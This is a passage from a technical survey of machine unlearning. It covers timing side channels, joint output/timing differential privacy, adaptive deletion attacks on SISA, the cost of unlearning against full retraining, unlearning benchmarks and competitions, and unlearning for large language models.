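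Gradient descent that stops when the gradient is small reveals more, because the number of steps grows with how far the deletion moves the optimum. Someone who knows how long a step takes can use the delay to estimate how much the deleted data influenced the model.

Running time can vary without revealing anything about the data. In the first algorithm by Ullah and colleagues, a slow deletion shows that a random batch included the example, but not what the example contained.

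### How differential privacy met the problem

Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, in *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, demonstrated timing attacks on systems that let outsiders run their own queries on a private database. One of their examples is a query that always returns zero but takes an hour if John Doe has watched adult films and less than a second if he has not. The answer is perfectly private because it never changes, but the delay reveals with certainty whether he has watched them.

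The Fuzz system splits each query into small queries on one record each and gives every small query the same fixed time. It waits if a small query finishes early, and stops any that run late and uses a default value instead. Without protection, one attack took 1.6 seconds when the target was in the database and 0.3 seconds otherwise. With Fuzz, it took 1.1 seconds in both cases, with a difference of less than a millionth of a second. Ordinary queries took 2.5 to 6.8 times as long with Fuzz, mostly because of waiting and padding.

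Default values are harder to use in unlearning. A default for one record barely changes a sum over thousands, but an operator who stops an unlearning run early may have no certified model to publish.

The time some programs take to draw random noise can also reveal how large the noise is, according to a finding cited in *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, by Ratliff and Vadhan (2024). An observer can then subtract the noise and undo the protection. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) covers such timing attacks, along with attacks on the rounding of random numbers. Certified unlearning also relies on hidden noise, so a badly chosen noise generator could undermine its certificate in the same way.

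### One guarantee for output and time

The remedy that researchers have developed is to treat the running time as part of the output. Let M(D) be the output on data set D and T(D) the running time. A program is *jointly output/timing private* if, for any two data sets that differ in one record and any set S of output–time pairs,

$$\Pr[(M(D_1),T(D_1)) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[(M(D_2),T(D_2)) \in S] + \delta$$

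Separate guarantees for the output and the running time would not be enough. Ratliff and Vadhan give the example of a program that reads a secret bit and returns a random one. It takes six instructions if the two bits are equal and seven if they differ. The output and the running time are each random on their own, but together they reveal the secret bit.

Their method for achieving joint privacy starts from a limit t on how much one record can change the running time. The program then waits for a random time before it returns its answer. They draw the delay from a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of its centre, and cut it off at zero because a delay cannot be negative. The cut-off is why this method needs a positive δ. For a given ε and δ, the average delay is

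$$t\left(1+\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the average delay is about 13 times t. One more record adds three instructions to a program that computes a sum, so the average delay is about 40 instructions, plus the fixed work of generating the delay. The ε and δ for the timing add to those for the output. An operator can therefore choose the two pairs separately, accepting a less accurate output for a stronger guarantee on the output and a longer wait for a stronger guarantee on the timing.

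Joint privacy with δ = 0 is harder to achieve. *Resistance to Timing Attacks for Sampling and Privacy Preserving Schemes* (Ben Dov, David and colleagues, 2023) considers tasks with an unlimited range of answers, such as counting records. It proves that any scheme that achieves this privacy for such tasks must give a useless answer with some fixed probability and have an infinite expected running time.

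The proof of a related result in *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (Ratliff and Vadhan, 2025) shows why useless answers occur. On an empty data set, the program usually stops quickly. With δ = 0, anything that can happen on an empty data set must also be possible on a million records, so the program could stop just as early there. In that time it can produce only a limited set of answers, the same for every data set, and these are far off for most large data sets. The probability of a useless answer can shrink as the data set grows if the program knows the data set's size and can draw large random numbers in one step.

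If the maximum size of the data set is public, the program can avoid the problem by always running for the worst-case time. Operators who unlearn can often do this, because they can announce a limit on the size of their training data.

### A joint guarantee for unlearning

The following definition carries the idea over to unlearning. It does not come from any of these papers. Let U be the model that the unlearning procedure returns and T_U the time it takes. Let R be a reference that receives only the retain set and the number k of deleted examples, and returns both a model and a time. The guarantee holds if, for every data set, every forget set of k examples and every set S of model–time pairs,

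$$\Pr[(U,T_U)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(D_r,k)\in S]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[R(D_r,k)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[(U,T_U)\in S]+\delta$$

The time that R returns is just a number, and R itself may take longer to run. If R instead had to be full retraining and return its true running time, and retraining never took less than an hour, then unlearning could finish in less than an hour with probability at most δ, so the guarantee would rule out the time savings that unlearning is meant to provide.

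In the earlier case, unusual examples trigger retraining half the time and ordinary ones 1% of the time. If deleting either kind leaves the same retain set, both running times must be close to that of the same reference. With a 1% rate for ordinary examples, ε = 1 and a tiny δ, at most about 7.4% of deletions of unusual examples could trigger retraining. The procedure fails because its rate is 50%.

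The first algorithm by Ullah and colleagues satisfies the guarantee for a single deletion, even with ε = δ = 0, if time is counted in gradient computations. Its running time depends only on chance, the batch size, the number of steps and the number of examples, and is independent of the model it returns. So R can train on the retain set and draw a running time from the same distribution.

The joint guarantee does not limit running time either. If the operator pads every run by the same amount, R's times can include the same padding and the guarantee still holds. An operator who wants unlearning to be both fast and discreet also needs a time limit.

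### The price of hiding the time

The simplest way to hide the running time is to publish every updated model after the same delay, set to the longest that unlearning can take. The observer then learns nothing from the delay, so a certificate for the model alone also covers the model and time together.

For methods that sometimes retrain, this removes the advantage in response time. On LSUN, every deletion would have to take about 124.5 seconds, slightly longer than retraining. Random delays would be even longer. Fast and slow deletions differ by about 124 seconds, so by the formula above the average delay would be 27 minutes. Random delays suit programs whose running time depends little on any one record, but with these methods one deletion can trigger full retraining instead of an update.

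A method with a low maximum running time can keep much of its speed advantage even when the operator hides the running time. In the earlier example with a limit on the gradients, an operator can hide it by always making five passes over the data to unlearn 100 examples, which is still more than four times as fast as retraining.

Without a limit on how far a deletion can move the optimum, gradient descent has no maximum running time to which every run could be padded. Ghazi and Ratliff, in *On User-Level Differential Privacy and Timing Attacks*, study a similar problem, in which one user can add any number of records and so change the running time by any amount. They prove that, in this setting, no algorithm can be both jointly private and accurate for queries with an unlimited range of answers, such as counting users, even if δ is positive and accuracy is required only on well-behaved data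 sets. Limiting the number of records per user makes joint privacy possible again. In unlearning, limiting the gradients or switching to retraining after a set time can play the same role.

How much of the saving is lost to padding also depends on what the observer can see. If the observer can see only when the new model is published, the operator can finish the LSUN update in half a second and use the computer for other work until the two minutes are up. People wait longer for the new model, but the average computation per deletion stays at about half a second. Publishing one new model every night has the same effect, as long as the night's work always finishes in time.

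If the observer can see the computer's workload or electricity use, waiting is not enough to disguise a fast deletion. The operator must run useless computations during the wait, which eliminates the saving in computation as well as the saving in time. Haeberlen and colleagues assume an observer at the other end of a network connection because someone on the same machine has too many other ways to detect what it is doing.

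### Requests that react to what people see

Many guarantees assume that people choose their deletions without looking at the published models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is often unrealistic. For example, if security researchers show that a model exposes certain people in its training data, those people may ask for deletion. Requests that depend on earlier publications are called *adaptive*. Chourasia and Shah measure how adaptive a requester is by the number of earlier publications the requester can use.

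Someone may react to a model without attacking it. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) contrasts Alice, who can respond to the effects of other people's deletions, with Bob, who cannot. The company processes all the requests together and publishes the final model, which then reproduces Bob's personal information when he can no longer object.

Adaptive requests can break even exact unlearning. SISA, a popular method, randomly divides the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each. After a deletion, the operator retrains only the model for the affected part. This is exact if people choose their requests in advance, because the remaining examples are still divided at random.

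Suppose that the data is divided into two parts, each with 20 photographs of cats, and that a requester can tell from the published models which cats are in which part. The requester deletes all the cats in one part, leaving 20 in the other. If the operator had retrained from scratch with a new random division, the remaining 20 would all fall in the same part only about once in 500,000 times. An observer can therefore tell that the operator did not retrain from scratch. Gupta and colleagues prove that such failures can occur, and demonstrate a practical attack on SISA with three standard image data sets.

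The problem arises because the requests depend on random choices that the operator made during training and still relies on. A method avoids this problem if it draws all its randomness after the request, as gradient descent on a strongly convex loss does when it adds fresh noise before each publication. Gupta and colleagues put Guo and colleagues' method in this group too, but that method draws a random vector during training and keeps it until the next retraining, so it is unclear whether it avoids the problem.

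Their general remedy uses differential privacy to protect the operator's random choices instead of the training data. Suppose that training and unlearning use m independent random choices, and that everything the operator publishes is (η, δ)-differentially private with respect to them. A guarantee for requests chosen in advance then extends to adaptive requests, but its ε grows by an amount of order

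$$\eta^2 m + m\sqrt{\delta/\eta}$$

With 10,000 random choices and η = 0.005, the first term is 0.25. With η = 0.5 it is 2,500, which makes the guarantee worthless. In the experiments, however, the attacks failed with much less noise than the theorem requires.

If people can see the running time, it is part of what the operator publishes. Suppose the operator of the cat classifier hides the division of the data by publishing only the two models' combined predictions. If each cat photograph slowed training by a different, recognisable amount, the requester could delete one unimportant example, time the retraining and work out which cats were in the same part of the data as that example. The requester could then delete those cats as before.

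A visible clock also makes slow-down attacks easier to plan. An attacker could plant several kinds of altered examples, request the deletion of one of each, and see which took longest. The attacker could then use the remaining requests to delete only examples of the slowest kind. A fixed publication time prevents the attacker from finding the slowest kind this way, but the planted examples can still waste the operator's computation.

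## What approximate unlearning is worth against full retraining in practice

An operator can choose between an approximate method and full retraining by comparing their costs per deletion request. Let R be the cost of one retraining and b the number of requests it serves, so that retraining costs R/b per request. Preparing the approximate method costs P, spread over the N requests that the preparation will serve. An unlearning run costs U on average, and with probability p it fails and the operator has to retrain anyway. The approximate method is cheaper if

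$$\frac{P}{N} + U + pR < \frac{R}{b}$$

The costs can be in gradient computations, hours or dollars. The condition is simple accounting, not a published theorem.

Suppose the preparation takes 20 training runs, as calibration with ten pairs of models does, and will serve 1,000 requests. If U is 1% of R and p is 1%, the left side is 2% + 1% + 1% = 4%. For an operator who handles every request immediately, b = 1 and unlearning takes 4% as much compute as retraining. If 25 requests arrive each month and one retraining serves them all, the two options take the same amount of compute. With 100 requests a month, retraining takes a quarter as much compute as unlearning them one by one.

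Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, measured the resources needed over eight successive unlearning requests on CIFAR-10. Their method, SALA, adjusts an existing unlearning method so that the model's score for each example approaches what retraining would give. One version finds these target scores by training many extra models, while the other takes them from checkpoints that the operator saves during the original training.

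| | Preparation | Total after 1 request | Total after 8 requests | Gap to retraining after 8 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0 s | 1,265 s | 9,854 s | 0 |
| SALA with extra models | 46,212 s | 46,419 s | 47,715 s | 0.15 |
| SALA with checkpoints | 50 s | 111 s | 461 s | 0.29 |

The last column measures how far the scores of individual examples differ from those after retraining, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The version with extra models saves about 1,040 seconds per request, so it needs about 45 requests to make up for its preparation time. The checkpoint version saves time from the first request, but its results are less close to retraining. It also needs a special training schedule, in which the operator trains two models on different halves of the data and then merges them. An operator with an ordinary model would have to train it again,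 and would make up the time at the second request.

### Batching on both sides

The checkpoint version takes about 51 seconds per request, so retraining becomes cheaper once about 24 requests can share it. But the operator can also unlearn requests in batches. If U_b and p_b are the cost and failure probability for a whole batch, the condition becomes

$$\frac{bP}{N} + U_b + p_b R < R$$

In the first example, handling 1,000 requests in batches of 100 takes only ten retrainings. The preparation for unlearning alone takes as much computation as 20 retrainings, so it isn't worthwhile however fast the unlearning method is.

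A method without expensive preparation can still save time on a batch, but failures become more likely. If each request has an independent 1% chance of forcing a retraining, a batch of 100 has a 63% chance. The running time may also grow. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Unlearn*, removed different numbers of images from a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, with these times in seconds:

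| Images removed | Full retraining | ADV+IMP | RUM | L2UL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,020.5 | 28.4 | 13.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 874.4 | 78.7 | 13.6 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 783.2 | 1,665.5 | 13.2 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 702.7 | 12,088.2 | 12.8 | 0.6 |

ADV+IMP, which relies on adversarial examples, takes 17 times as long as retraining for the largest forget set. RUM, which divides the forget set into groups of similar examples, takes about the same time throughout.

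L2UL, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses a small neural network to predict the new weights from the old weights and a summary of the data. Its half-second running time excludes the time needed to train that network. In the default setting for smaller models, the operator first trains 1,000 pairs of models on random samples. One model in each pair is trained with a forget set and the other without it. The predicting network also learns from these samples, so the operator may have to retrain it too when someone requests deletion.

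Many requests may arrive at once. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* gives the example of a language model trained on novels by members of an authors' guild, who could coordinate their requests. One retraining could then fulfill all of their requests.

Batching deletion requests adds almost no computation when the operator would have retrained anyway. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) points out that many providers periodically retrain their models to keep them up to date, and could satisfy all waiting requests at the same time. For these providers, the main benefit of approximate unlearning is a shorter wait for deletion.

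### What a legal deadline changes

Article 17 of the GDPR does not specify a number of days for erasure. Article 12(3) requires an organisation to tell the person, within one month of receiving the request, what action it has taken (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). The organisation may extend this by two months where necessary, considering the "complexity and number of the requests". The Hungarian data protection authority, NAIH, explains that a large number of simultaneous requests can justify an extension. The European Data Protection Board's guide *Respect individuals' rights* mentions only complexity.

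These rules set a deadline for reporting on the request but do not limit how long retraining may take. A cautious operator would still aim to finish the deletion within the month.

Monthly batches are too slow to meet a 30-day deadline, because a request that arrives just after a batch closes has to wait for the next batch to close and then for the retraining. If retraining takes ten days, batches must close at least every 20 days. With 25 requests a month, each retraining serves about 17 requests instead of 25, which raises the cost per request from 4% to 6% of R. The approximate method that broke even with monthly batches is now cheaper than retraining.

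The deadline also affects how serious a failed run is. If retraining takes ten days, the operator can try an approximate method first, cap its time, and still retrain before the month is over. But if retraining takes two months, every failure means a missed deadline or an extension. At a 1% failure rate, this happens to about ten of every 1,000 requests, however low the average running time is.

Many unlearning methods need the forget set, so an operator who waits to run them also has to keep that data until the run. An operator who plans to retrain can erase it immediately. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) warns that keeping the data adds to the risk for the people in it.

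### The first NeurIPS competition

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition with a time limit that the machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted in 2023. The organisers trained a ResNet-18 network to predict people's age groups from photographs of their faces. Each of the 1,121 teams had to write a program that would make the network forget roughly 2% of its training data, but the teams could not see the data or the network.

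The organisers ran each program 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For every forgotten photograph, they looked for the test that best distinguished the unlearned models from the retrained ones, and estimated ε from its error rates. For example, a test that is wrong about 10% of the unlearned models and 10% of the retrained ones implies an ε of at least about 2.2. Each additional 0.5 of estimated ε halved the points for that photograph. The final score also fell if the unlearned model was less accurate than a retrained one.

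According to the report, the time limit was roughly 20% of the retraining time. Slides by the organisers (Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning*) give 10%. In practice, all 512 runs had to finish within eight hours, an average of 56 seconds each, so a single run could take longer. Finishing early earned no points. The winning team used larger batches of images to fit eight rounds of training into the limit instead of six.

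About 40% of the entries beat the organisers' baseline, which briefly continued training on the retain set. Liu puts the winning score at about 0.12, compared with 0.06 for the baseline and 0.19 for retraining. Several of the best entries also beat published methods, but Triantafillou and colleagues note that the teams had developed their entries to improve this score. Some photographs were hard for almost every method to forget, with an estimated ε close to 6, the highest value the test could measure.

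The entry that forgot best reset 99% of the network's weights and then trained for 3.2 passes over the retain set, compared with 30 for the original training. It also lost the most points for accuracy. Since so few of the original weights remained, much of its result may have come from a short retraining.

Checking the entries took far more computation than retraining once. Triantafillou and colleagues warn that an approximate method loses its purpose if evaluating it before use takes more computation than retraining. An operator could spread that computation over many requests, but only if the method works equally well on new forget sets and new data, which is not certain. When the organisers tried the winning method on handwritten characters, they searched 27 combinations of settings and found none that worked well.

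### What reported times leave out

More recent benchmarks differ in whether they report running time. *SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026) defines measures of elapsed time, peak memory and processor use, but its demonstration reports only forgetting, accuracy, privacy and distance between weights. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports time and extra memory, and its method is about 15 times as fast as retraining. It also finds that methods that prepare during training, such as SISA, make deletion faster but need much more memory for saved models.

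Timings can be rough. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) finds approximate methods 8 to 96 times as fast as retraining, but calls its timings "indicative only" because three experiments shared one graphics processor. *Unmerge* (2026) includes regular accuracy tests in the times for competing methods, but stops timing its own method before testing. The tests add little to the times of two competitors but make up about a third of the time for another, NegGrad+.

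Some methods do much of their computation before they change any weights. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that Selective Synaptic Dampening, a popular method that weakens the parameters most important to the forget set, spends most of its computation estimating that importance. A running time measured only after this step therefore leaves out most of the computation.

Tuning can take longer than unlearning. *Deep Unlearn* (2024) used 300 trial runs to find good settings for each method before the ten evaluation runs. If a run takes 2% of the retraining time, 300 trials take as long as six retrainings. That may be acceptable to an operator who can reuse the settings for many requests, but someone with a single request would do better to retrain.

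A benchmark also records the time of a run whether or not the run succeeds. Andreou and colleagues tested a method that trains the model on random labels for the forgotten examples. When they used it to make a ResNet-18 forget a random 0.1% of the data, the model's accuracy on the forgotten images was on average 49 percentage points below that of a retrained model, with a standard deviation of 34 points over ten repetitions. The tiny forget set explains some of this variation, but an operator using such a method still has to check every run and repeat or replace the bad ones, which adds to U and p.

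The speed of the retraining baseline matters just as much. Retraining an image classifier on CIFAR-10 took about 8 minutes in *Learning with Unlearning*, 12 to 17 minutes in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, about 20 in Xiao and colleagues', and 46 in Dolgova and Stich's block-wise noise experiments. The networks, hardware and accuracy targets differed, so these times can't be used to rank the papers. An unlearning run of 51 seconds would be about 9 times as fast as the quickest of these baselines and 55 times as fast as the slowest.

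Full retraining can be faster than unlearning. *Privacy Preservation through Practical Machine Unlearning* (2025) compared SISA, using a random forest designed for deletion, with retraining a standard random forest. SISA was slower on average. According to the paper, retraining will probably lose this advantage on larger data sets.

### When an unproven saving is enough

Whether a fast method needs a certificate depends on why the operator is removing the data. Liu distinguishes removing data because people have withdrawn permission to use it from removing data to correct a model's behaviour. In the second case, the operator can often test the result directly. Zhang and colleagues added mislabelled points to an artificial data set until a classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to about 50%. After L2UL removed those points' influence, accuracy returned to 100%. A proof of indistinguishability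 would add little here, and the method is useful as long as the time saved justifies the preparation.

For privacy, the operator wants none of the data's influence to remain, which tests cannot prove even though they can detect influence. Averages can also hide failures for individual people. After eight requests, the checkpoint version of SALA was close to retraining in average accuracy, but an attacker who knew the unlearning method could still tell forgotten images from unseen ones 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

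A speed-up without a guarantee is hard to interpret. Returning the old model unchanged is faster than any unlearning method, so a claim of "15 times as fast as retraining" is informative only with evidence of how much the model forgot. An unproven method can still be a sensible temporary measure until the next scheduled retraining, but it should not replace that retraining if the operator has promised that the data will have no further influence.

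### Large language models

Retraining a large language model from scratch for one deletion request is usually too expensive, so almost any approximate method looks cheap by comparison. But certificates do not cover models this large. Most require convex losses, and the general bound on unlearning time guarantees no saving at this scale. Liu adds that methods based on differential privacy need too much memory because they compute a separate gradient for each example.

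It can even be unclear what to delete. The fact that someone is president may appear in countless news articles, books and messages.

Deletion is much easier if the data was used only in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. Full retraining then means repeating the fine-tuning from the saved base model, so R may be small enough to make this practical. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a July 2025 meeting where experts suggested training the base model on safe data and waiting until fine-tuning to add data that people may later want removed.

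The largest recent unlearning contest for language models used data of this kind. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with one and seven billion parameters on invented stories, invented biographies and real Wikipedia biographies, then asked teams to remove about half of the documents. The organizers discarded any run that exceeded a preset time limit. They also kept the final test documents secret, partly because a team could otherwise have scored well by retraining on the retain set alone. Retraining may have been feasible for the invented documents because the base model had never seen them.

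The final score combined memorisation of the documents, resistance to an attack that tries to recognise them, and general knowledge, but did not compare the model with a retrained one. The best team scored 0.706 out of 1 on the larger model. The second team did better at suppressing the documents' content but scored only 0.048 for resistance to the attack. By the contest's formula, the attack therefore separated forgotten biographies from unseen ones almost perfectly. The model may still have remembered the biographies, or it may have become so bad at them that they stood out. The team's own paper, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), says that the contest's measures are not enough to show successful unlearning.

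Further training gives more evidence that fast methods often hide knowledge without removing it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearned models can quickly recover much of the forgotten material from a few hints or a little related training. A model that had never seen the material could not recover it from so few hints.

Other methods leave the large model unchanged and alter its output. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) runs two small models alongside the large one. If the large model has N parameters and each small one has n, the extra computation is about 2n/N of the large model's own, or 20% for a ten-billion-parameter model with two one-billion-parameter small models. The paper reports almost no added delay for users, because the small models run on separate processors, but the extra computation continues for as long as the model is in use. By the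 usual estimate, training takes about three times as much computation per token (a word or part of a word) as generating text. The extra 20% would therefore equal the computation of one retraining after the model had processed 15 times as many tokens as it was trained on.

The experts in Gray and Smith's summary agreed that developers did not yet routinely use exact or approximate unlearning, and mostly relied on filters that block unwanted output. Filters are fast to update, but users may find ways around them. The experts also discussed saving up deletion requests for the next scheduled retraining, though one expected this to become less practical as developers update existing base models instead of training new ones.
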